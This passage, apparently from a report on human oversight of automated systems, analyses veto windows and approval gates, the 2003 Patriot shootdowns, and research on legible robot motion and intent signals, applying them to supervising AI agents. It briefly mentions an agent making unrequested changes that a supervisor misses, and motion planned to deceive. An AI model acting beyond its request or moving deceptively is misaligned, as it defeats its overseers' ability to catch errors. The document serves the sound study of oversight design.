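Suppose the supervisor looks at the agent's notices at random moments, at an average rate of L times a minute. The chance of at least one look within a window of w minutes is then

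1 − e^(−Lw)

Someone who looks once every 10 minutes on average has L = 0.1. This person has a 10 per cent chance of seeing a notice within 1 minute, 63 per cent within 10 minutes, and 95 per cent within 30. Even with a window as long as the average gap between looks, the person misses more than a third of the notices, because random looks sometimes come close together and leave long gaps elsewhere.

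A longer window catches more errors but delays every action, including the good ones. Let each minute of delay cost c. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, H the harm it would do, and q the probability that a supervisor who looks in time recognises the error and stops it. The expected cost of an action is then

cw + pH[1 − q(1 − e^(−Lw))]

The first part is the cost of waiting and the second is the harm that still gets through. Extending the window by a minute adds c to the first part and takes about LpqH·e^(−Lw) off the second. That saving shrinks as the window grows, since the supervisor has probably looked already. The best window is the one at which the next minute costs exactly as much as it saves:

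w = (1/L) ln(LpqH/c)

If LpqH is less than c, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best window is zero.

Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and would cause $10,000 of harm if it were. A supervisor looks once every 10 minutes and catches half the errors they look at, and delay costs $0.50 a minute. At first, waiting saves $5 a minute, which is 10 times what it costs. The best window is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 2.3, multiplied by the 10 minutes between looks, or 23 minutes. Without a window, the expected harm is $100 per action. A 23-minute window reduces the expected harm to $55 and adds $11.50 in delay costs, for a total of $66.50.

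The best window grows with the logarithm of the harm, so making the harm ten times larger adds only 23 minutes. Below $1,000 of harm, there should be no window. The best window also depends on how often the supervisor looks. It is about 15 minutes for someone who looks every 5 minutes and about 31 minutes for someone who looks once an hour. If the supervisor looks less than once every 100 minutes, the formula gives zero, because waiting for them costs more than they are likely to save. A veto window is the wrong protection for that supervisor. The designer should send an alert that makes them look, limit what the agent can do, or use an approval gate, rather than let the agent go ahead unsupervised.

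The calculation depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful:

- The supervisor looks at random and at a steady rate. Real people have meetings and go to sleep, so they may be absent for hours at a time.
- Understanding and stopping take no time. If they take 2 minutes 45 seconds, as in the payment example, the window has to be that much longer, or about 26 minutes.
- The cost of delay rises evenly, and the harm stays the same however long the action waits.
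- The supervisor never stops a good action by mistake.
- The chance q of catching an error stays the same however many notices arrive and however long each one stays up. Habituation would lower it.

Olson notes that the longer an aircraft takes to respond to a pilot's instruction, the less likely the pilot is to detect an error, because people forget what they were expecting to see. On long flights, a relief crew may even be watching the results of an instruction that somebody else entered. A supervisor who comes back to an agent's notice after 23 minutes may also have forgotten what they asked for, so the notice should repeat the original request.

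### What silence should mean

We can use the same model to compare a veto window with an approval gate. At a gate, the action waits until the supervisor looks at it, and this delay averages 10 minutes and costs $5. The supervisor sees every wrong action and stops half of them, so the expected harm is $50. The total is $55, less than the veto window's $66.50. The gate catches more errors and also causes less delay, because a good action can proceed as soon as the supervisor has seen it, whereas every action under the veto window waits the full 23 minutes.

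A "go ahead now" button on the veto notice would remove most of the delay and cut the total cost to $59.50, still slightly more than the gate would cost.

This result depends heavily on when the supervisor comes back. If they leave at six on Friday evening and return at nine on Monday morning, an action held at a gate waits 63 hours, and the delay costs $1,890. The supervisor's review is worth only $50 on average, so the agent should treat silence over the weekend as approval. If the possible harm were $1 million, the review would be worth $5,000, and the action should wait until Monday. Designers can make this comparison before they decide how the agent should treat silence, but they need to know the longest time the supervisor is likely to be away as well as the average.

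Pilots have long worked both with approval gates and with automation that may start an action by itself. Aviation researchers call the first management by consent and the second management by exception. In *Automation management strategies*, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly favoured consent, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference moved towards exception when time was short, when they had a lot to do or when the task wasn't critical.

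People have the least attention to spare for catching mistakes when they are busy, so a busy pilot's preference for fewer questions is safe to follow only for tasks where a mistake does little damage. In the same survey, 78.2 per cent of the pilots said automation had surprised them at some point. Many also thought overriding it was too easy, too difficult or, in some cases, both.

People can miss a problem even when automation needs their consent to act. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) reports an experiment in which thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction included goals that couldn't all be met or because the automation carried out a reasonable instruction in the wrong way. The pilots could refuse what the automation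 proposed, but they often missed the conflict and let the action through, especially under time pressure.

They did worst when the automation was at fault, and worst of all when it did more than they expected. Olson's review gives an example. When a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits the pilot has entered for the descent. This makes sense if the new runway means approaching from the other direction, but not if the new runway is parallel to the old one. Pilots tend to check for what they expect to see, so they find the new runway and don't notice that the altitude limits are gone.

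An agent that fixes a bug and also tidies up three other files creates the same problem, because its supervisor looks for the fix, sees it and approves without noticing the other changes. A request for approval should therefore list anything the supervisor didn't ask for first. The experiment tested only management by consent, so it can't show whether the same pilots would have caught more or fewer conflicts under management by exception. It does show that people can answer a required approval request without understanding what they are being asked to approve.

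A person can still be under time pressure at an approval gate, even though the gate is supposed to remove it by making the software wait indefinitely for a response. An aircraft keeps descending during that wait. A supervisor with a customer on the phone and a deadline at noon has much the same problem, even if the approval box has no timer.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience working with Patriot, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot, so the system holds fire if the operator does nothing. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

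In either mode, a Patriot missile crew has a minute at most to judge a target. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a class presentation at MIT, gives about 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the target, and another 20 to choose a launcher and load the data.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the display showed the Patriot crew an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Patriot's software classified missiles partly by their flight path, and its criteria were so broad that a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The system also sent the aircraft an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft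 answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer because its equipment had a fault the airmen didn't know about.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. It isn't clear that this was a veto window in the strict sense. According to the Ministry, the crew fired the missile themselves, whereas Bertuccelli reports a belief that the shootdowns happened in automatic mode. The difference may have mattered less than it should have, because the crew had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They were likely to let an engagement go ahead whether the system needed their approval to fire or would fire unless they stopped it.

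Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew thought a missile was on its way to kill them, so every second of delay seemed very dangerous. The window model assumes that c is known in advance, but here it depended on whether the missile was real, which the crew needed time to find out.

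The crew also had few ways to check whether the aircraft was friendly. Their battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. More time to respond helps most when the supervisor has other information to check.

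After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In effect, they used a control meant for something else as an approval gate. Hawley describes how it failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. He either didn't know that they were in automatic mode or forgot it in the rush. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. With no real target to hit, the missile struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

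The officer gave approval without knowing that anyone had requested it, because "prepare" and "fire" had become the same command, with no separate step between them. An agent's interface can create the same hazard if a "resume" button also releases every action waiting for approval.

A second opinion did not help either. A news report in the AI Incident Database, summarising the military's findings, says that one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told headquarters, which made the same mistake, as did another battery seconds later. Their agreement may have been a symptom of the fault, though anyone watching would have taken it for confirmation. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft could produce such false tracks. Similarly, if a company has one AI model check another's planned actions, both could make the same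 mistake if they read the same misleading file.

An Army inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. The general who asked for an investigation of the crews' performance had described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." After decades of working with the system, Hawley thinks people are very bad at staying alert through long uneventful stretches and then taking over at once, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably.

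The rarity of real targets made the operators' job even harder. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real target. Operating rules designed for a heavy missile attack, with a largely automatic system and operators who trusted it, didn't suit airspace full of friendly aircraft. The speed did have benefits, since Patriot probably stopped all nine missiles and none caused damage or deaths. The Board nevertheless recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

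Immediately after the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific shot. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile would often arrive before the approval did. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the approval requirement would have done.

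## Robot movement that shows its goal early

People have more time to stop a robot if they can tell sooner what it is about to do. The robot's movement can show them this, so it may not need a screen or a voice. An arm reaching across a table gives some idea of what it will pick up, and its designer can choose a path that makes the target clear in the first second rather than the third. Robotics researchers have worked out how to calculate such paths and have tested, mostly with videos, whether people read them correctly.

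### Legible and predictable paths

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that moving as people expect (predictability) often conflicts with making the robot's intentions clear (legibility). This is because predictability depends on people inferring the movement from a goal they already know, while legibility depends on them inferring the goal from the movement. Researchers had often assumed that predictable movement would also be legible.

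Suppose a robot is fetching a green bottle that stands just to the right of a red one. A person who knows the robot's goal expects its hand to go straight to the green bottle. A person who doesn't know the goal can't tell which bottle the robot wants for most of the reach, because a straight reach for the red bottle would start in almost the same way. If the hand swings out to the right first, its movement is less predictable, but the second person can rule out the red bottle almost at once. With only one bottle on the table, a straight reach is both predictable and unambiguous.

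### Estimating what an observer believes

To choose a legible path, the robot's software needs a model of how people guess goals. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, take theirs from psychology, where experiments suggest that people, even infants, expect others to act efficiently. The software measures efficiency with a cost, such as the length of the path. For each possible goal G, it asks how costly the whole trip would be if the robot were going there by way of the path so far, and compares this with the cheapest trip from the start:

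P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × e^(−(cost so far + cheapest cost from here to G)) / e^(−(cheapest cost from start to G))

P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved. A goal stays probable if the path so far is a sensible way to reach it, and becomes exponentially less probable as the detour grows. The software then scales the probabilities of all the goals to add up to 1.

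Here is an example with path length as the cost. A robot hand starts at (0,0), and two objects stand at (1,2) and (−1,2). The observer thinks each is equally likely, and both are 2.236 units from the start. The hand is going for the one on the right. Halfway along the straight path it is at (0.5,1), which is 1.118 from the right-hand object and 1.803 from the left-hand one. Going left from there would cost 0.685 more, so the probability of the right-hand goal is

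1 / (1 + e^(−0.685)) = 0.665

If the hand instead swings out to (1,1), it is 1 unit from the right-hand object and 2.236 units from the other. The difference is 1.236, which raises the probability to 0.775. The whole path is 2.414 units long, only 8 per cent longer than the straight one.

A legible path has to raise this probability early. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore average the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement and give earlier moments more weight:

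legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with for example f(t) = T − t

T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls steadily throughout the movement. A rough calculation can use only the start, the halfway time and the end, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. The end has zero weight because anyone can see by then which object the hand has reached. The probability at the start is 0.5 for both paths. The straight path then scores (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.665) / 1.5 = 0.555, and the exaggerated path scores 0.592.

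The software starts with the most efficient path and repeatedly bends it slightly to raise the score. This exaggerates the movement, though nobody programmed it to, because exaggeration makes the goals easier to tell apart. Exaggeration is another of Disney's twelve principles of animation. The closer together the objects are, the wider the hand swings. If three objects stand in a row, the best path to the middle one is straight, since leaning either way would suggest a neighbour. The path may also pass nearer to an obstacle than people expect if that makes the goal clearer, so a designer has to weigh clarity against the risk of a collision. Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* shows that the same mathematics can produce deceptive motion.

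A software agent can often choose the order of its steps, and that order could show its goal early, as a robot's movement can. An agent that is going to archive old emails and an agent that is going to delete them may both begin by listing the emails. If the archiving agent creates an archive folder first, its user can tell the two jobs apart before any messages move. This is only an extension of the idea, because the robotics experiments didn't test anything like it.

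Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test the model with videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some participants watched either a straight or an exaggerated reach and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it was given. Scores averaged 6.75 for exaggerated reaches and 5.73 for straight ones, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of path explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

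Other participants drew the path they expected before seeing the video, then rated how well the video matched their drawing. The straight path matched better for the dot and the human, as the theory predicts, but not for HERB. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, and got five different explanations. One expected the robot to take extra care not to knock over the other object, another thought it would push against that object for support, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The model depends on what the observer considers efficient, and people don't agree about that for an unfamiliar machine.

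### When exaggeration goes too far

In the formula, the cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the software scales the probabilities. As a result, if the hand in the example moved as far out as (3,1), the formula would give the right-hand object a probability of 0.87, higher than before, even though the path would be more than twice as long as the straight one. A person watching would probably wonder what was wrong with the robot. The model can't account for that reaction because its list of goals contains only the two objects.

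Dragan and Srinivasa deal with this by setting a maximum cost for the path, where cost adds up squared speed rather than distance. They call this limit a trust region, and inside it they trust the model to describe how people think. They tested seven limits on the moving dot, from one that allowed only the straight path to one that allowed enormous detours, and had 297 usable responses. Scores improved as the limit rose to 40, then stopped improving. To the researchers' surprise, scores didn't fall significantly even at a limit of 320.

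With the largest detour, people either answered almost immediately or waited until the end, so the scoring missed any confusion in between. In a follow-up test, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement and guessed which object the dot was heading for. Confidence in the right answer was highest at a detour limit of 40. At 320, people were more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. A supervisor would often have to decide partway through the movement whether to intervene.

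People may not exaggerate their movements when they want others to understand them. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) filmed 14 people reaching for one of two bottles. In one condition the experimenter ignored them, and in the other they tried to show the experimenter which bottle they were after, without pointing or looking at it. Their reaches took 750 milliseconds on average when they were trying to communicate, compared with 650 when they were ignored. Their hands also opened fully at an earlier stage of the reach, which none of them had noticed. Many changed their grip, for instance taking the bottle from the top instead of the side. Noticeable exaggeration was rare and occurred mainly when one bottle was partly in the way of the other.

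The team then programmed these habits into a simulated robot arm and showed 30 people videos of every combination. Participants stopped each video when they thought they could name the target. Their score for each video was the share they had watched, or 1 if they named the wrong target.

| Cues in the robot's movement | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Exaggeration | 0.629 |
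| Exaggeration and changed grip | 0.493 |
| Slower movement and changed grip | 0.460 |
| All four cues | 0.444 |

Exaggeration alone made people worse at guessing the robot's goal. Kebüde and colleagues suspect that the sideways swing was hard to interpret on a flat screen from a single camera angle. They also exaggerated the movement in only one direction. That may explain why their results conflict with Dragan and Srinivasa's, but it also means a path designed for one viewpoint can mislead someone standing elsewhere.

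The score is a share of the video's length, so slowing the arm down can improve it even if people need just as many seconds to answer. This would still help a supervisor, because a slower movement leaves more time to intervene once they have recognised the action.

### Moving the revealing pose forward

Gielniak and Thomaz, in *Anticipation in Robot Motion*, use a method that doesn't require a list of goals. They take a gesture that already exists, such as a wave recorded from a person, and rearrange it so that its most informative pose comes sooner. They call this pose the symbol. For a pointing gesture, it is the outstretched arm and finger. Their algorithm works in four steps:

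1. It compares how much the matching joints of the two arms move, to find out whether the gesture uses one hand or both.
2. It works out which way the palm faces in every frame and groups the frames in which the direction is nearly the same. It takes the largest group as the symbol, on the assumption that a gesture spends most of its time in the pose that carries its meaning.
3. It looks for groups that the robot can pass between smoothly, by comparing short runs of frames.
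4. It takes the route with the fewest transitions from the opening pose to the symbol, then continues to the final pose. A wave keeps its original number of repetitions.

The method fails for very simple gestures in which the palm hardly turns, because the frames then give it nothing to sort.

Gielniak and Thomaz ran three experiments with Simon, a humanoid robot with a head, a torso and two arms. The first tested whether the algorithm picks the right pose. Each of 224 people saw one still image from each of 13 gestures and typed what they thought the robot was doing. The images showed either the symbol, which is the pose the algorithm picked, or one of six other poses, and 32 people saw each image. In 12 of the 13 gestures, people recognised the symbol more often than any other pose. The exception was reaching, where a neighbouring frame did 3 per cent better. Recognition from the best image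 varied widely, from nearly 94 per cent of people for a bow to only 9 per cent for a gesture meaning "Mmm... tasty".

For the second experiment, the researchers chose six gestures that people had recognised fairly well. They showed 82 people either the original or the rearranged version of each and asked them to stop the video as soon as they could name the gesture. Correct answers came 697 milliseconds sooner on average for the rearranged gestures. Answering sooner didn't seem to reduce accuracy much, since at least 37 of the roughly 41 answers for each version of a gesture were right. People gave 74 per cent of their correct answers to the rearranged gestures before the symbol appeared, so the movement leading up to it must also have helped them.

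The button stopped a video of the robot, Simon, rather than the robot itself. Gielniak and Thomaz thought this was safer, and they didn't want Simon to freeze in a revealing pose while people decided what to type.

In the third experiment, 210 people saw videos that cut off at different points. The rearranged gestures were easier to recognise only if the video ended between 40 and 100 per cent of the way to the symbol. In shorter videos people saw too little of either version, and in longer ones they saw the symbol in both. Anticipation therefore helps a viewer only during a fairly short stretch of the movement. The 697 milliseconds are nearly three times the quarter of a second that game designers allow for a reaction, but only about a quarter of the average time that drivers needed to take over an automated car. That could help someone who already has a hand on the stop button, but would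 hardly help someone who is answering email.

### Being sure and being right

Showing a robot's forethought before it acts can make people more confident about what it is doing without making them right more often. For *Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011), a Pixar animator created clips of a robot opening a door, delivering a drink, showing a person where to go and asking for help to plug itself in. In one version of each clip, the robot showed forethought before it acted. At the door, for example, it looked around the handle and scratched its head. In the other version, it began the task without first showing forethought.

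The 273 respondents described what they thought the robot was trying to do. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained either of two keywords, which were "open" and "enter" for the door. Forethought made no significant difference to how many answers were correct (p = 0.37). The task mattered far more. 84 per cent of descriptions matched a keyword for the door clip, but only 29 per cent did for showing a person the way.

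Respondents who saw the robot show forethought were still surer of their answers, averaging 5.69 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.20 for those who did not. They also found the robot more appealing and approachable. In later clips, respondents thought a robot that looked pleased or disappointed after the task seemed smarter than one that showed no reaction, whether or not it had succeeded.

This combination is worrying for anyone who supervises a robot, because a person who feels sure has less reason to check. The test of correctness was crude, though. The keywords for showing someone the way were "direct" and "greet", so a respondent who wrote that the robot was guiding the visitor would have been marked wrong. A door in the picture also reveals the answer, whether or not the robot scratches its head. Respondents could replay the clips, so the experiment couldn't show whether the robot's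 show of forethought helped them understand sooner.

A more recent study, *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite pattern. In it, 210 people watched short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and predicted what it would do next. Without any signal, they were right about 14 per cent of the time, roughly what random guessing among the six answers would give. When Spot leaned towards a turn or crouched to let a pedestrian pass, they were right about 44 per cent of the time, but their average confidence fell slightly, from about 4.7 to 4.2 out of 7. They were right 88 per cent of the time with written announcements and 82 per cent with spoken ones, and both kinds made them more confident.

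People's confidence therefore doesn't show whether they have understood a robot's movements. Designers have to ask them what they think the robot will do and compare the answer with what it does. Researchers also know little about how the results change over months of exposure. People might enjoy seeing a robot scratch its head before every door at first, but stop noticing it within days. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (Schulz, Torresen and Herstad, 2019) reviewed 27 studies and listed long-term tests among the work still to do.

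### Gaze and arm together

People often look at an object before they reach for it, and robots can do the same. In *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task*, Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues (2025) seated 28 people opposite NICO, a child-sized humanoid, with a touchscreen between them. NICO turned its head towards one of seven invisible targets on the screen, moved its arm towards it, or did both. The arm stopped after 60 or 80 per cent of its path. At a beep, participants had two seconds to touch the spot they thought NICO was indicating.

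People were most accurate with both the head and arm cues. The head alone was a better guide than an arm that stopped at 60 per cent, but a worse one than an arm that stopped at 80 per cent. People responded fastest with the head alone. Everyone did that part first, but practice should have made the later parts faster, so the order probably doesn't explain the result.

A robot could therefore turn its head first to show roughly where it is going, then move its arm to show the target more precisely. How much precision people need depends on the scene. Across the arm conditions, the average error was 121 millimetres when the arm stopped early and 85 millimetres when it stopped late. With errors of this size, people could tell whether the robot was heading for a cup or for a kettle at the other end of the table, but not which of two neighbouring cups it was heading for.

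### When people have to act on what they see

Participants in all these experiments stopped a video, typed a description or touched a screen, and nothing they did changed the robot's action. The studies measured recognition and people's impressions of the robot, but recognition is only the first part of an intervention.

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched a different coloured cup for each order, and the participant had to work out which cup it was reaching for and collect the ingredients for that colour. Each person worked with three kinds of movement: legible, predictable, and "functional", which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything.

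When the cups stood close together, participants identified the right one 33 per cent sooner with legible than with predictable movement. They also completed the order sooner, but not significantly (p = 0.27). One reason, seen in videos, was that some participants guessed the right cup early and began collecting ingredients, but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure. Such checking wastes time in a café but would be a good habit in a supervisor, and legible movement gives the supervisor time for it. When the cups were far apart, legible movement had no advantage.

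Functional movement did much worse, though the comparison was somewhat unfair because the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible path from a small set. The path twisted because the planning method samples positions at random, but one participant thought the robot was searching before choosing a cup, and another said it had "tricked me". People look for intentions even in meaningless movements, so a robot that doesn't telegraph its actions may still give people a definite but wrong idea of what it will do.

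When a pedestrian meets a robot in a corridor, the robot's destination is usually obvious and of little use, as Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) point out in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. The pedestrian needs to know on which side the robot will pass. In the paper's first experiment, 45 people walked up and down a hallway putting stickers on boards at either end while a robot came the other way. Participants walked more smoothly when the robot's movement signalled the passing side than when it signalled the destination, especially if the robot updated its choice as they moved. They also found the passing-side signal less demanding. Similarly, a software agent should telegraph the part of its plan that would change the supervisor's decision. "Tidying the customer database" gives the agent's goal, but the supervisor may need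 to know whether the agent will merge duplicate records or delete them.

Goyal and colleagues also extend the observer model to people who aren't paying full attention. They divide the costs by a number, λ, that grows with distraction. In the earlier example with two objects, a λ of 4 would reduce the probability at the exaggerated point from 0.775 to 0.58, and at the straight one from 0.665 to 0.54. The exaggerated path is still clearer, but the difference is two thirds smaller. In a second experiment with 45 people, legible movement still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, though their ratings of the robot didn't consistently improve. This is encouraging for supervisors who are doing something else, although they may never look at the robot, which pedestrians can hardly avoid meeting.

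None of these experiments measured whether people stopped a robot that was about to do the wrong thing. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, because its participants could correct the robot while it was moving. The system is for people with motor impairments who steer a robot arm with a joystick. The software guesses which object the user wants and helps the arm towards it. Normally the arm takes the shortest path, so when two objects are close together, the user can't tell which one the software has guessed. Liu and colleagues made the assistance legible, so that the arm's movement reveals the guess.

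In the first test, 20 people steered a dot on a screen. Halfway through each trial, the system paused and asked them which object it had guessed. With ordinary assistance, they answered correctly 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. With legible assistance, they were right in 96 per cent of trials, or 99 per cent when the movement was even more exaggerated. Some disliked the more exaggerated version and found it too assertive.

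In a second experiment, 15 people used a joystick to guide a real robot arm to one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced the effort they put into the joystick by 27 per cent but made the average reach 12 per cent longer, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Liu and colleagues conclude that people relaxed once they saw that the robot had correctly inferred their goal. Relaxing is a benefit only if the inference is right, and the researchers didn't test what happens when the software assigns high confidence to the wrong goal.

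If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely, so doing nothing counts as approval, as it does in a veto window. If the user keeps steering, the software blends the two commands. The user's share starts at 60 per cent and can fall to 20 per cent when the software is confident and the robot's hand is close to its target. At 20 per cent, a user who saw the arm closing in on the wrong box and pulled the joystick all the way back would only slow it to 60 per cent of its speed. If the user kept pulling, the software should eventually revise its guess, though perhaps not before the hand reached the box. A separate stop button would avoid the problem, as would a rule that gives the user full control whenever they steer against the robot.

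## Lights, displays and warnings that announce a machine's next action

A robot can lean towards a turn before taking it, but no body movement clearly means "I will start in ten seconds" or "I haven't seen that box". Designers use lights, screens, sounds and projections for messages like these. Such signals can also be easier to read than movement, as written announcements were in the experiment with the four-legged robot Spot.

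A light can signal a turn that the robot never makes. Movement mostly lacks this weakness, because a robot that leans into a turn has already begun turning. People therefore have to judge whether to believe an added signal, as well as notice it and know what it means.

### What signals show, and where they appear

*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers and found 172 separate signals in them. Just over half, 93, announced a movement or something the robot was about to do to an object. Another 39 showed the robot's state, such as whether it was running or which objects it had detected. Of the rest, 27 were requests for help, such as telling someone to press a lift button, and 13 only drew attention to the robot.

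More than half of the signals were meant for an observer, the review's term for a person who, like a supervisor, mainly watches the robot and must be ready to take over. State signals can be especially useful to supervisors because they may appear before the robot plans any movement. If a robot marks every object it has detected but not a box in its path, the supervisor can tell before the robot sets off that it is likely to hit the box.

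These examples from the review show how much the signals vary:

| What the signal shows | Example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| State | The word "stop" or "moving" | A screen on the robot |
| Next action | The number of the bin the robot will reach into next | A screen on the robot |
| Path | The route a robotic forklift is about to take | Projected into the surroundings |
| Space the robot will use | A translucent red sphere around a robot arm | A headset |
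| Timing | A coloured progress bar for the distance still to go | A strip of lights on the robot |

Projectors and headsets can put a signal at the place it refers to. If a screen shows "7", people have to find bin 7, an extra mental step that a spot of light on the bin removes. Similarly, a software agent editing a contract can announce a change to clause 14 in a chat window or mark it in the clause itself.

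Signals also differ in how long they last. Some appear only when they are relevant, so people tend to notice them. Others stay visible throughout the task, so people can compare the robot's plan with what it is doing. The two kinds can work together. In one experiment that Pascher and colleagues describe, people did best when a humanoid robot both displayed the number of its next bin and moved in a way that showed which bin it was.

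### Seeing a robot arm's path before it moves

In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) tested whether it matters where people see a robot's planned path. They asked 32 people to judge 14 arm movements by Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. The arm had to cross a table covered in blocks, and participants said whether it would hit any.

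Each person did this in three ways. First they watched the arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they thought it was about to hit a block. Then, in alternating order, they used a monitor and a HoloLens, a headset that draws images over the wearer's view of the room. Both displays showed the planned path as a series of blue arms that darkened from start to finish, while the real arm stayed still. Participants changed their viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard when using the monitor, and could walk around the table when wearing the headset.

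| | Watching the arm | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Average time per path | Not comparable | 19.4 seconds | 12.0 seconds |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 37.1 | 42.3 | 35.4 |
| Felt able to predict collisions, out of 7 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

People were significantly more accurate with the headset than with the monitor or when just watching the arm. They also took 38 per cent less time with the headset than with the monitor. (The paper gives 62 per cent, which is the time saved as a share of the headset time.) The monitor was not significantly better than just watching the arm.

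In the headset and monitor conditions, the arm waited for an answer, as at an approval gate. When people only watched, it kept going unless they stopped it, as in a veto window. The headset helped much more than the monitor, most likely because it showed the path among the real blocks. Both displays also gave people extra time, and practice from having watched the arm first, either of which could explain part of the headset's advantage over watching.

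Accuracy alone can mislead, because someone who calls every path a collision will never miss one. Rosen and colleagues therefore also calculated d′, a measure of how well people tell the two cases apart:

d′ = z(share of collisions caught) − z(share of safe paths wrongly called collisions)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that a person can't tell collisions from safe paths. The scores were 0.82 for watching, 0.94 for the monitor and 1.79 for the headset. For someone with no bias towards either answer, a score of 1.79 means catching about 81 per cent of collisions and raising a false alarm on about 19 per cent of safe paths.

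That would cause trouble in ordinary work, where collisions are rare. Suppose 10 paths in 1,000 would hit something. This person would stop 8 of them, along with about 184 of the 990 safe ones. A real supervisor would soon become more reluctant to press the button and then miss more collisions. The participants also had nothing else to do, so their low workload scores don't show how much attention the headset would take from someone with other work.

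### Trusting a signal and understanding it

A livelier display can win people's trust without being any clearer. For *See What I Mean?*, Ebisu, Yu and colleagues (2025) recruited 37 people passing through a university atrium to guide Cozmo, a small robot with a screen for a face, through two mazes. Participants could see fires but not walls, while the robot could see walls but not fires. After each move, the screen showed which way the robot suggested going next. If the participant gave no command within four seconds, the robot moved by itself, so people had very little time to veto a suggestion.

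The suggestions appeared as cartoon eyes or as icons resembling street signs. One group saw animated versions of both, and the other group saw still ones. Afterwards, participants wrote what they thought each signal meant, and graders scored each answer from 0 to 2.

| Display | Average score for meaning | Mazes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Still icons | 1.40 | 56% |
| Animated icons | 1.32 | 50% |
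| Animated eyes | 0.89 | 68% |
| Still eyes | 0.84 | 71% |

The animated group trusted the robot more, rating it 7.9 on an 11-point scale compared with 6.1 in the other group, and was also more satisfied. But how well people understood the signals depended mainly on whether they saw icons or eyes, and animation made little difference. How well people thought they had understood wasn't significantly related to their comprehension scores, although the groups were small enough that a moderate link could have been missed.

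People completed more mazes with the eyes, even though they understood them less well. This may be chance, since there were only about 18 attempts with each display. It may also be partly because the robot had no information about the fires. A participant who correctly read an arrow as "go left" could still lose points by letting the robot go left into a fire. Someone supervising an AI agent similarly needs to know what the agent intends to do and whether it has overlooked anything.

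### Cars that tell pedestrians they will stop

A human driver can wave a pedestrian across the road. An automated car may have nobody at the wheel paying attention, so researchers have tried giving it lights, written messages and crossings projected onto the road. They call these external human-machine interfaces.

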